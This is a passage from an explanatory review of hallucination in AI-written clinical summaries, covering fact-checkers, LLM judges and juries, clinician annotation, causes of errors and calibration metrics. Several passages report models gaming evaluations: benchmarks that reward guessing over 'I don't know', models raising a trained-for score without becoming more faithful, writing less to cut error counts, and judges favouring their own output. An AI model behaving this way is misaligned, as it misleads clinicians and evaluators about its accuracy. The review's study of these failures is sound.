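| Whole sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |

VeriFact is probably about as good as one clinician at checking sentences and somewhat worse at checking single claims, which is still impressive for an openly available model from 2024. The preprint's abstract compares the 92.7% with the 88.5% and suggests that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician at fact-checking, but the two figures are based on different units and different standards. A consensus is easier to agree with than a single colleague because it removes much of the individual error. If two clinicians each matched the consensus 94% of the time and made independent mistakes, they would agree with each other only about 88% of the time (0.94 × 0.94). By the same reasoning, a typical clinician would match the consensus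 on about 92% of sentences.

The figures also come from the best of 72 configurations, and the settings mattered a lot. In one series, agreement on single claims rose from 70.9% with 5 retrieved facts to 88.8% with 50, because a true claim looks unsupported when the search misses the evidence. The order of the facts can also matter. One claim was that a patient's confusion came from taking the sleeping pill Ambien instead of methadone. The judge rejected it when the facts were listed by relevance, but accepted it when the same facts were listed in chronological order.

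Splitting text into facts can also introduce errors. The model took a sentence listing several tests and several negative findings, and extracted the claim that a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eyes. *FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) found that some models produce up to 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as others when splitting clinical notes. This difference changes the hallucination rate even if the number of errors stays the same. For example, one false fact is 10% of ten facts but less than 4% of twenty-six.

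VeriFact cannot detect omissions, because it only checks what the summary contains. It also treats the record as true, so it will count an outdated diagnosis copied from an old note as supported. It has trouble with statements by people who know things that aren't in the record. On doctor-written summaries, its agreement with the consensus was at best 65% for single claims, or 79% when "Not Supported" and "Not Addressed" counted as one label. A hospital that checks drafts after physicians have edited them should expect results between those for model-written and doctor-written text.

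### LLM judges and juries

An LLM judge can also grade a whole summary at once. *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical benchmarks, includes a prompt for scoring a model's note from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy and completeness. The judge is given the note, the doctor-patient conversation and a reference note. This is quick to set up, but a developer can't tell from an accuracy score of 4 which sentence is wrong.

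LLM judges have become common. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 7 healthcare studies of them from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. Recent judges can agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *ReLay* (2026), GPT-5.2 checked claims in plain-language summaries of medical research against the original abstracts. It matched the majority of three medical annotators on 90.9% of 77 claims, while pairs of annotators agreed on 86% to 90%. This task was easier than checking a discharge summary, because a research abstract is much shorter and tidier than a hospital record.

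Judges have known biases. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which judges were influenced by an answer's length and position and favoured their own output. The paper considers it an open question whether judges can assess completeness as a skilled clinician would. *Faithfulness metric fusion* (2025) notes that language models tend to overestimate faithfulness, although metrics without a language model performed much worse on its summaries of everyday conversations. The instructions and evidence given to a judge can also change the result a great deal, as in the Augnito Research test.

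Having several models vote makes the result less dependent on any one of them. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) tested a jury of ten models on hospital stays of 30 Stanford patients. For each patient, senior physicians read the original discharge summary and chose three facts that a good summary must contain, such as a new diagnosis or a follow-up appointment. The jury then voted on whether each AI-written summary included each fact. Seven physicians answered the same questions, and their majority answer served as the standard.

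The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On summaries from a GPT-4o system, the jury reached 0.81, compared with an average of 0.67 for a single physician judged against the other six. The uncertainty range for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.29, so the jury was at least about as good as one physician but not clearly better. On summaries from a second system using DeepSeek-R1, the jury's kappa was only 0.02 higher than the physician average.

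These results are mainly about omissions. The jury checks whether three chosen facts are present, so it would miss an invented allergy unrelated to them. It also cannot catch an omission that nobody anticipated, and because the key facts come from the physician's own summary, they are unlikely to include anything that physician forgot. The jury did check for contradictions of the key facts and reported rates of 10% to 25%, but the comparison with the seven physicians covered only whether facts were present. Such a jury is probably best used alongside a tool like VeriFact, which checks everything in the summary but cannot detect omissions.

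### Double annotation by clinicians

Clinicians remain the standard for all these tools, but they are slow and often disagree. In Hegselmann and colleagues' study, the two annotators each took 12 to 18 minutes per summary, even though the summaries were only about 100 to 165 words long and they checked them against a single section of the notes. They worked separately, then discussed their differences and agreed on a final list of errors.

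In 100 model-written summaries, the final list had 114 hallucinations. Both annotators had independently found 67 of them (59%). One annotator had found 80 in total and the other 101. Their discussion also removed many false alarms, including 35% of what the first annotator had marked. A study with a single annotator can therefore miss almost a third of the hallucinations and report a similar number of false alarms.

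Counting errors can hide disagreement about where they are. When the researchers compared only the number of hallucinations each annotator marked per summary, agreement was high, at 0.826 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the overlap score was 0.44 when they compared which words the annotators had marked.

Using two annotators also makes it possible to estimate how many hallucinations both missed. If their chances of spotting an error were independent, the true total would be about 80 × 101 ÷ 67, or 121, and both would have missed about seven. The real number is probably higher, because an error subtle enough for one annotator to miss is more likely to be missed by the other.

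Chung and colleagues' clinicians also had difficulty agreeing. They agreed on 88.5% of individual claims in model-written summaries, but on only 34.0% of those that at least one of them had labelled "Not Supported". The second figure is lower partly because it excludes every claim that all of them accepted. But when three people split two to one, only one of their three pairs agrees, or 33%, so an average of 34.0% means that split votes were normal. The published counts for all statements in the study imply that when one clinician chose "Not Supported", both colleagues did the same less than a tenth of the time.

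### Why rare errors make agreement look high

When nearly all sentences are faithful, a checker can agree with clinicians almost all the time without finding any errors. In Asgari and colleagues' study, doctors marked 191 of 12,999 sentences as hallucinated. The table shows how two imaginary checkers would perform on those sentences. Checker A never flags anything, while Checker B catches 80% of the hallucinations and wrongly flags 3% of the faithful sentences.

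| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated sentences flagged (of 191) | 0 | 153 |
| Faithful sentences flagged (of 12,808) | 0 | 384 |
| Agreement with the doctors | 98.5% | 96.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.41 |
| Share of flags that are correct | none raised | 28% |

Checker A has the higher agreement even though it is useless. Kappa ranks the two checkers correctly, but a hospital would learn more from recall and precision. Recall is the share of hallucinations that the checker flags (80% for B), and precision is the share of its flags that are correct (28% for B). Almost three out of four of B's warnings would be false, so a physician might soon start ignoring them.

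Precision also depends on how common the errors are, so results on artificial test sets can look better than they would in a hospital. Ye and colleagues' detector for discharge summaries found 90.9% of contradictions with a precision of 76.5%, well ahead of the older methods they compared it with. They tested it on 1,103 sentences into which a language model had inserted errors. Real summaries presumably contain far fewer contradictions, so at the same false alarm rate, a much larger share of the detector's warnings would be wrong. Hegselmann and colleagues found that GPT-4 caught about a fifth of the naturally occurring hallucinations in model-written summaries, with a precision of 13%. That model is now old, and its task was harder because it had to mark the words at fault.

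A noisy checker can still be useful for comparing models, because many of its mistakes cancel out in an average. *CHI* (2026), a study of news summaries, therefore tests metrics separately on ranking models and on flagging individual summaries, and a metric that passes the first test may fail the second.

A high average can also hide a few very unfaithful summaries. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) reports a mean faithfulness score of 0.944 and a median of a perfect 1.0, but at least one summary scored 0. The researchers reviewed all 23 summaries that scored below 1.0 by hand. This could reveal false alarms, but not hallucinations that the software had missed in the summaries with perfect scores.

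### What a study must measure to claim a reduction

A study that claims to reduce hallucination needs to count the statements that the source record contradicts or doesn't support, with and without the new method, under one stated definition. Ideally, two clinicians would do this independently without knowing which version they were reading. A better ROUGE score is no evidence of a reduction, and a better entailment score is weak evidence. Williams, for example, found that adding research abstracts to the prompt raised the average entailment probability by 0.0125. With 1,800 pairs of summaries, the change was statistically significant, but it is tiny and could come from wording that the entailment model happens to score higher.

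If software counts the errors, clinicians should check a sample of its verdicts for both versions, including sentences it did not flag, where any missed errors would be. *AgenticSum* (2026), which introduces a method for making clinical summaries more faithful, used a small LLM judge, LLaMA-3-8B, to grade hallucination from 1 to 5, and an online survey in which people picked the summary with more hallucinated content. Both measures can suggest which version is better, but neither counts the false statements a doctor would encounter. Developers who train a model to score well on one measure also need a different one for the final test, since the model may have learned to raise its score without becoming more faithful.

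The study must report omissions and length as well, because a model can lower its number of hallucinations per summary simply by writing less.

Finally, the sample has to be large enough. A study would need roughly 3,200 sentences from each version, or about 110 notes of the length that Asgari and colleagues examined, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hallucination rate from 1.47% of sentences to half that. It would need more if errors cluster in a few notes, as they did in that study. Each configuration in that study produced 25 notes, which is enough to distinguish only much larger improvements from chance.

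## Why do models write things the record does not say?

Researchers have proposed several causes of hallucination, which need different remedies. If models learn to add facts by imitating doctors, developers should clean the training data. If models replace a phrase in the record with a familiar one, cleaner data may not help much. Researchers have tested some of the causes in experiments, changing one thing and counting errors with and without the change. For the others, they have only correlations or theoretical arguments.

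### Imitating doctors' summaries

Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce the doctor's summary when given the corresponding notes. If the summary mentions a follow-up appointment that isn't in those notes, training makes the model more likely to mention an appointment, even though it cannot learn where the doctor got the fact.

Doctors' summaries also contain many facts that the record does not. The annotators in the study by Hegselmann and colleagues found about 2.9 hallucinations per doctor-written summary, nearly all of them unsupported additions, and about 1.1 per model-written one. The doctors' figure is probably inflated because the annotators checked against only one section of the notes. In *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record*, Adams (2024) compared doctors' summaries with notes from throughout the stay and still found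 about 40% of the summaries' clinical terms missing from the notes. Software did the matching, so some of that 40% may be synonyms it failed to recognise.

These counts don't prove that imitation causes hallucination, but Hegselmann and colleagues also ran an experiment. They removed or replaced the hallucinations in the 100 doctor-written summaries, then fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on the original summaries and another on the cleaned ones. They also tested GPT-4 with five original examples, five cleaned examples, or none in its prompt. Each version summarised the same 20 new cases, and the annotators checked the results in shuffled order.

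| Model | Examples | Hallucinations per summary | Missing key facts per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 |
| Llama 2 | 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4 | 5 original | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4 | 5 cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4 | None | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Cleaning the training examples cut Llama 2's hallucinations by 40%. The summaries stayed about the same length and missed no more key facts, so the model did not improve simply by writing less. In one made-up case, the note recorded only that the patient took metformin. The model trained on the original summaries wrote an instruction to increase the dose to 1,000 mg twice a day, while the model trained on the cleaned summaries gave no dose. Both wrongly included an instruction to continue antibiotics at home.

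This is probably the most direct evidence for any of the proposed causes, but the experiment was small. The totals were 52 and 31 hallucinations, and the number per summary varied widely. If we treat the two sets of summaries as independent, the 95% range for the effect is from 2.4 fewer hallucinations per summary to 0.3 more. A case-by-case comparison might narrow that range. Contradictions also did not fall (three with the original examples, four with the cleaned ones), so imitation may explain additions better than contradictions.

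Imitation probably matters less for models not fine-tuned on hospital summaries. GPT-4 did about as well with no examples as with cleaned ones. But Adams found that two fine-tuned open models, Mistral and Zephyr, were highly prone to adding clinical terms that were not in the notes, and in a 2026 study in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, errors rose after ordinary fine-tuning.

### When a likely phrase beats the stated one

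In the invented pneumonia example, the note prescribed three more days of doxycycline and the model wrote seven. The input and the patterns a model learned in training both affect the probability of each next token. After "Please take it for", the note makes "three" more likely, but "seven days" may have appeared often in training texts about antibiotics. If the training patterns have the stronger effect, the model will write "seven" even though the correct number is in the input.

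Chance can add to the problem. Many systems pick the next token at random, in proportion to each token's probability, so a wrong token with a 10% probability will appear about one time in ten. But chance can't be the whole explanation, because Asgari and colleagues still found hallucinations in GPT-4's notes when they set its "temperature" to 0, which makes the software choose the most probable token.

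*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested this kind of conflict by asking six models questions about documents in which the researchers had altered a fact. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document and 30 mg with the original reference page, which gave 30 mg. When the researchers changed the page to 45 mg, it answered 45 mg. When they changed it to 3, 12 or 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg.

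The same pattern held across the dataset. The further the altered value was from the correct one, the less often the models used it. This result is experimental, because the researchers controlled the size of the change. They also found that models followed the document less often when the models had assigned a high probability to their own first answer. That result is a correlation, because the researchers measured the models' confidence but didn't change it.

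When the document was right and GPT-4o's first answer was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 90% of the time and kept its own answer 4% of the time. That is reassuring, but the risk is concentrated in unusual facts, which can be the most important ones in a record. A doctor may have prescribed a very low dose because the patient's kidneys are failing, and a model that changes it to the usual dose could cause harm.

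Models override their input much more often in some studies than in others. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts two earlier results. Models kept their learned answer 47% of the time in one study, where researchers had swapped a name in the text, but followed the text 96% of the time in another, where it argued fluently for the unfamiliar answer. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence in the text. Hospital notes are terse and rarely include arguments for the facts they contain, so they may be closer to the first case, but neither study tested them.

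How much a model's training interferes with its use of a source also depends on the task. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested models on passages that agreed or conflicted with what the models had learned. Conflict made almost no difference when the models had to copy a sentence from the passage, but it made a large difference when they had to paraphrase or draw an inference, even though they were told to use only the passage. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 percentage points lower with implausible conflicting passages than with passages that matched its training.

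Some of those passages were absurd, such as one that recommended motor oil for toothache, and few hospital notes are that strange. The paraphrasing task was also multiple choice, which is different from writing a summary. Still, the results suggest that copying doses and dates word for word is safer than letting a model rephrase them. Plain-language summaries for patients need the most rephrasing, so they may be the most prone to errors.

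Conflict can also mislead the software that checks summaries. In the toothache case, GPT-4o, as the judge, marked an answer wrong because the advice was dangerous, even though the answer matched the passage. On 50 examples, it agreed with a human annotator less than humans agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.79 against 0.90). An LLM judge may therefore accept a common phrase for the same reason the summarising model wrote it.

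*Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (Paschali, Aali and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test on medical summaries. The researchers changed terms in radiology impressions, for example from "mild" to "severe", and had six models rewrite the impressions for patients. GPT-5-mini, which scored best on faithfulness, reflected the changes fully in about 40% of its summaries, partly in about 42%, and not at all in about 18%. It also hallucinated in 28% to 30% of the summaries.

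This experiment shows that summaries don't reliably follow changes in the source text, but not why. A model that drops the word "substantial" may only be simplifying, which would make the error an omission. Some impressions had as many as 16 changes, and some substitutions were deliberately implausible. GPT-5 did the grading and agreed modestly with two trainee radiologists (0.55 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect), who agreed with each other no better.

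Individual errors are even harder to interpret. *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts* (2025) describes a summary that said a patient received antibiotics for 24 hours, when the hospital had monitored the patient without antibiotics for over 24 hours. The model may have replaced the record's wording with a more familiar phrase, or it may have dropped the word "without".

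### Do training and tests reward guessing?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general explanation in two parts. The first concerns arbitrary facts, such as the birthdays of people who are not famous. If a birthday appears once or never in the training text, the model has no pattern to infer it from. The paper shows that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training.

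This result follows from a broader one. Suppose we used a model's probabilities to sort an even mix of valid and invalid statements. Then:

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − corrections

The corrections are small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones and the model's probabilities roughly match how often things occur in its training text.

The second part explains why the errors survive later training. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of an answer can expect 0.3 points from guessing and 0 from saying "I don't know", so guessing always gives the higher expected score. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose test instructions such as "answer only if you are more than 90% confident", with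 a penalty of 9 points for a wrong answer. The same guess would then be worth 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 points on average.

Kalai and colleagues rely on mathematical proofs and a review of benchmarks. They did not train models under different scoring rules and compare how often the models hallucinated, and they did not study medical summaries.

It is unclear how much of this applies when the model has the patient's record. The birthday argument mostly doesn't, because the model can look the fact up. The inequality still holds for models with a prompt, but if the model can easily tell supported statements from unsupported ones, the sorting error would be close to zero, and so would the minimum writing error. A model writing a summary can also avoid guessing by leaving a statement out.

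The record often lacks something the summary is expected to contain. Visit note templates, for example, may have headings for allergies, smoking and follow-up even if nobody discussed them. In the UCSF emergency department study, about four in five of GPT-4's hallucinations either filled redacted gaps or concerned follow-up care, so these seem to supply something the record lacked. This fits the guessing explanation, but we would also expect it if the model had simply learned that emergency summaries usually end with follow-up advice.

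Scoring with ROUGE may also encourage guessing, because an invented follow-up appointment raises the score if the doctor's summary mentions one, and otherwise lowers it no more than any other unmatched text of the same length.

Contradictions are different because the correct fact is in the input. Kalai and colleagues give an example of this kind, in which DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". They attribute this to a poor model, partly because the model receives the word as tokens rather than individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. If contradictions in medical summaries have a similar cause, better models should help more than better scoring rules.

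### Instructions and workflow

Developers can change a prompt in minutes, so it would be useful to know how much the prompt affects errors. Asgari and colleagues tested different versions of a prompt with GPT-4, using 25 consultations for each. The table shows the total errors in each version's 25 notes.

| Error | Structured prompt | Revised prompt | Facts extracted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major hallucinations | 4 | 1 | 25 |
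| Major omissions | 24 | 10 | 47 |
| Minor omissions | 114 | 74 | 188 |

Both the structured prompt and the revised prompt forbade content that was not in the transcript and allowed "not mentioned" as an answer. The revised prompt had a more detailed template, let the model mark a problem's status as "unknown", and included instructions to record exact quantities and important negative findings. It also dropped a warning that every decision was "life or death". Because so much changed at once, we can't tell which change helped, if any did.

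The fall from four major hallucinations to one is weak evidence that the two prompts differ. If they were equally good and the five errors fell between them at random, a split at least this uneven would occur 37.5% of the time. The drop in major omissions from 24 to 10 is stronger evidence, since chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time.

When GPT-4 listed the facts first, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and minor ones from 5 to 29. If errors occurred independently, two equally good methods would produce a split at least as uneven as 4 and 25 only about once in 10,000 comparisons. One garbled list could cause several errors in the same note, so the true odds are less extreme, but the extra step very probably did harm in this system.

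The study doesn't establish why, but one plausible reason is that a list of facts loses context. "No" means little without the question that came before it, and the model had only the list when it wrote the note. The rise in omissions fits this explanation, because a fact missing from the list could not appear in the note. But the prompts also differed, and the experiment covered only one model from 2023 and one way of extracting facts, so it is not good evidence against fact extraction in general.

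Another series of prompts asked GPT-4 to fill in a fixed set of fields for an electronic record. Over four versions of the prompt, major omissions fell from 61 to 0, while hallucinations fell from 4 to 3. The drop in omissions is clearly real, but the drop in hallucinations could easily be chance. Instructions may do more to prevent omissions than hallucinations, but hallucinations were so rare in these batches that an improvement would have been hard to see.

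The best results probably also overstate how well the prompts work. The researchers revised their prompts after seeing the errors, then tested the new versions on the same consultations. They also tried 18 configurations, and the best of 18 small batches will look good partly by luck. A hospital that adopts the best-scoring prompt should expect somewhat more errors than the study found. Even rewording an instruction without changing its meaning can change the summary, the problem that soft-prompt calibration addresses.

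### Wrong, repetitive and long records

Sometimes a summary is wrong because the model accurately repeats a mistake in the record. *MEDEC* (2024), a benchmark for finding errors in clinical notes, cites a US survey in which one in five patients who had read a clinical note reported a mistake, and 40% of those patients thought it was serious.

AI tools now write part of the record, so one model's mistake can become another model's source. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested this on records from 300 hospital stays that predate such tools. They had a model reword a passage in a note, then made a second version that also raised the possibility of a diagnosis found nowhere in the record. Six other models summarised the stay from each version.

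The added diagnosis appeared in 2.5% to 31% of the summaries, depending on the model and the type of diagnosis. The models nearly always presented it as a possibility, and turned it into a confirmed diagnosis in at most 0.6% of cases. The two models with the highest accuracy ratings passed it on most often, perhaps because a model that follows its input closely also repeats the mistakes in it. Standard quality scores barely changed. The exact rates are uncertain, because a clinician who reviewed 24 of the added diagnoses thought ten were not really unsupported additions.

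Liu and colleagues also tested repetition, which is common because doctors often copy text from one day's note to the next. They added copied passages that made up as much as half of the record, and the summaries changed little. Repetition alone therefore doesn't seem to be a major cause of errors, at least in records of up to about 32,000 tokens.

When AI-written summaries of earlier notes accounted for a quarter of the record, the share of supported claims in the main model's final summary was 3.7 percentage points lower than with copied text of the same length. This difference may not reflect more hallucination, because a claim counted as supported only if the doctor's own summary supported it. The model's summaries also contained about four more claims on average, and the share of contradicted claims hardly changed. Many of the extra claims may have been true details that the doctor had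 left out.

There is less evidence about very long records. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which models had the most trouble using information from the middle of a long input. In the *ClashEval* study, adding four related documents to each question lowered accuracy and led to more answers that matched neither the document nor the model's first answer. This was an experiment, but it used short factual questions. Adams found that error rates rose as summaries got longer, but this is only a correlation, and patients with long summaries probably had more complicated illnesses.

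### Misheard conversations

An AI scribe has an additional source of error because the software that transcribes the recording can get words wrong or attribute them to the wrong speaker. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how scribes work, notes that a clinician's question may be recorded as the patient's statement. For example, "Any chest pain?" could become a report of chest pain. A study that checks notes only against the transcript could not detect this error.

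*Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, another review, cites an evaluation in which speech recognition got about 7.4% of words wrong, compared with 0.4% for professional transcription. In a 500-word note, that would be 37 errors instead of 2. Many of the errors in the evaluation were clinically significant, such as wrong drug names or measurements. Speech recognition also makes mistakes with negations and left-right distinctions. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* gives an example in which "upper right canine" became "upper left canine". A reader couldn't detect this mistake from the transcript alone, and a dentist could treat the wrong tooth because of it.

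It is much less clear how many of these mistakes end up in the final note. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, researchers staged medical visits in which an interpreter made scripted mistakes. More than half of the mistakes appeared in notes from two commercial scribes, and mistakes in interpreting the patient got through more often than mistakes in interpreting the clinician. This shows that scribes often pass on bad input, but the interpreter spoke the mistakes aloud, so the result doesn't measure how often scribes mishear.

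*Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* lists the link between speech-recognition accuracy and note errors as a question for future research. A language model could repair some misheard words from context, but it could also turn a garbled phrase into a fluent false statement. Developers could measure the overall effect of transcription errors by having the same model write notes from a machine transcript and a human-corrected transcript of the same visits, then checking the notes against the recordings.

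## What does "calibration" mean for a summary?

Researchers use the word "calibration" for four different goals:

- summaries that stay much the same when someone rewords the instruction
- a model that ranks good summaries above bad ones
- confidence that matches how often the model is right
- a review threshold that keeps missed errors below a set limit

A method can achieve any of these four kinds of calibration while the summary stays wrong. In the invented pneumonia example, the draft had the patient taking doxycycline for seven more days instead of the three in the note, and that error could remain even if a method achieved all four.

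### Four goals with one name

Soft-prompt calibration aims for steadier output. In *SPeC* (2023), Chuang, Tang and colleagues added a soft prompt, a set of trained number vectors, to the model's input alongside the written instruction. They tried ten instructions with similar meanings and measured how much the ROUGE scores varied. Less variation makes a model more predictable, but it could still wrongly write "seven more days" under all ten instructions. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) reports many such errors on medical exam questions. Gemma 2, a small open model, chose the same wrong answer under all five prompt styles on 77 of 200 questions, so checking those answers by rephrasing the questions would have given false reassurance.

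Calibration tuning is extra training that teaches a model to rank better summaries above worse ones. In *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) trained models on four candidate summaries per document. In one version, the model learned to give higher probabilities to candidates closer to the reference summary. This training brings the model's ranking closer to a chosen score, so a poor score gives poor results. With one way of choosing candidates, hospital summaries moved 0.16 standard deviations closer to the references, but their faithfulness score fell by 0.12. The ranking also only compares candidates with each other, so if all four contain "seven more days", the model can rank them perfectly without learning anything about the right number.

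Confidence calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Likewise, about 70% of the summary sentences that a well-calibrated model gives 70% confidence should be faithful. "Seven more days" could have 70% confidence and be among the 30% that are unfaithful.

Conformal risk control uses labelled examples to set a threshold that keeps an average error rate below a chosen limit. In *CARE*, a model scores how well the record supports each summary sentence, and software flags those with low scores for a clinician to check. The main tests used a limit of 15%, which allows about one document in seven to contain an unflagged hallucination. The system could miss "seven more days" and still meet its limit. Even if it flags the sentence, the draft doesn't change until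 a clinician corrects it.

### How to measure confidence calibration

To measure confidence calibration, researchers need a confidence score for each statement and a judgement of whether the statement is right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes three sources of confidence: the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, a stated figure such as "I am 80% sure", and behaviour such as hedging. These can disagree, so a study should report which one it used.

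The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Software groups statements with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over all groups of (group's share of statements) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to 100 sentences, of which 90 are right, and 70% confidence to another 100, of which 80 are right. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.10, and each group has half the sentences:

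ECE = 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.075

The model's confidence was too high for the 95% sentences and too low for the 70% ones. ECE counts both errors the same way, although overconfidence is usually more dangerous in a medical record.

ECE also depends on how the sentences are grouped. If the software put all 200 sentences in one group, average confidence would be 82.5% and accuracy 85%, so ECE would drop to 0.025. The model would be no better, but its overconfidence on some sentences would partly cancel out its underconfidence on others.

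For summaries, ECE also depends on what counts as a hallucination. In the Augnito Research test, the same notes had a hallucination rate of 9.1% under lenient instructions and 35.2% under strict ones. A model that gave every claim in those notes 91% confidence would have an ECE of almost zero by the lenient standard and about 0.26 by the strict one.

A hospital can't simply look up how well calibrated a model is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

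### Calibration is not detection

Suppose 30 of 2,000 summary sentences (1.5%) are wrong, which is close to the rate Asgari and colleagues found. Model A gives every sentence 98.5% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, because 98.5% of the sentences are right, but its scores don't show which sentences are wrong.

Model B gives 50% confidence to 100 sentences, of which 73% are right, and 90% confidence to the other 1,900, of which 99.8% are right. It is poorly calibrated because its confidence is too low in both groups. But a clinician who checked only the 100 low-confidence sentences would find 27 of the 30 errors.

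| | Model A | Model B | Model B with corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 98.5% for all | 50% or 90% | 73% or 99.8% |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.105 | 0 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.015 | 0.023 | 0.011 |
| Errors among the 100 least confident sentences | 1 or 2, by chance | 27 | 27 |

AUROC measures detection as the probability that a randomly chosen correct sentence has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a correct sentence counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It reflects both calibration and detection, but Model A still scores better here than the uncorrected Model B.

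With enough labelled sentences, a developer can easily fix Model B by replacing 50% with 73% and 90% with 99.8%. This kind of correction can't help Model A, because it gives the same number to right and wrong sentences. Separating right sentences from wrong ones is harder than correcting the numbers, and more valuable to a hospital that wants to find errors.

Statisticians know this weakness of ECE well. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that a classifier can ignore its input and still have an ECE of zero. According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), all earlier calibration measures share this problem. On any of them, a forecaster who always gives the average rate scores at least as well as one who honestly reports a different probability for each case. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that when accuracy is high,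 uniformly high confidence gives a deceptively low ECE. In the example above, a model that was 100% sure of everything would have an ECE of 0.015.

An experiment on radiology reports shows the same gap between calibration and detection. In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) studied a model that writes reports from chest X-ray images, which is a different task from summarising. They trained it to add a confidence score from 0 to 10, and rewarded scores that matched an automatic measure of the report's quality. ECE fell from 0.642 to 0.106, but average report quality did not improve (0.257 before training, 0.252 after) because the training, by design, adjusted only the confidence scores.

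The researchers then compared the scores with three clinicians' ratings of 50 reports. ECE was low, at 0.099, but AUROC was only 0.644, so the scores were a weak guide to which reports needed attention. In a larger automatic test of scores for single sentences, the radiologist's own report supported about 42% of all the model's sentences. This rose to 64% for sentences with a confidence of 10, but that still left more than a third unsupported, and only 53 of the 6,317 sentences received a 10.

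### Must calibrated models hallucinate?

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a theorem that uses yet another definition of calibration and covers a different task from summarising. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a summarising model that is both calibrated and faithful, even though the paper's title seems to.

In the theorem, a model learns from a collection of documents and then writes statements without a prompt. The statements concern arbitrary facts, such as the birthdays that Kalai and colleagues later used as their example. Calibration here means that the model's probability of writing such statements matches how often they occur in the kind of text it learned from. The argument has three steps:

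1. The training documents leave out some true facts. The share of training facts that appear exactly once is a good estimate of how often a new document would contain one of these missing facts.
2. A calibrated model must therefore write statements that were not in its training documents about that often.
3. The model cannot tell which of these new statements are true. Since false ones vastly outnumber true ones, nearly all the new statements it writes will be false.

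This gives a minimum rate of hallucination:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts that appear exactly once − miscalibration − corrections

The bound holds with 99% probability when the corrections are 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) + 7 ÷ √(number of training documents). Suppose half the facts appear exactly once, there are 100,000 possible falsehoods per fact, and the model learns from a million documents. The corrections are 0.003 and 0.007, so a perfectly calibrated model would hallucinate in at least 49% of its statements.

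The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The training documents are independent samples from a world that doesn't change.
- Each document contains at most one fact, and none contains a falsehood.
- There are far more possible falsehoods than facts.
- After training, every statement the model has not encountered is equally likely to be true, and the model has no pattern that would help it guess.

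Because of the last assumption, the theorem doesn't apply to arithmetic, where a model can learn the rules. Facts that appear many times in the training text don't raise the minimum. Kalai and Vempala concede that real text, with several facts per document, might lead to fewer hallucinations than their simplified world does.

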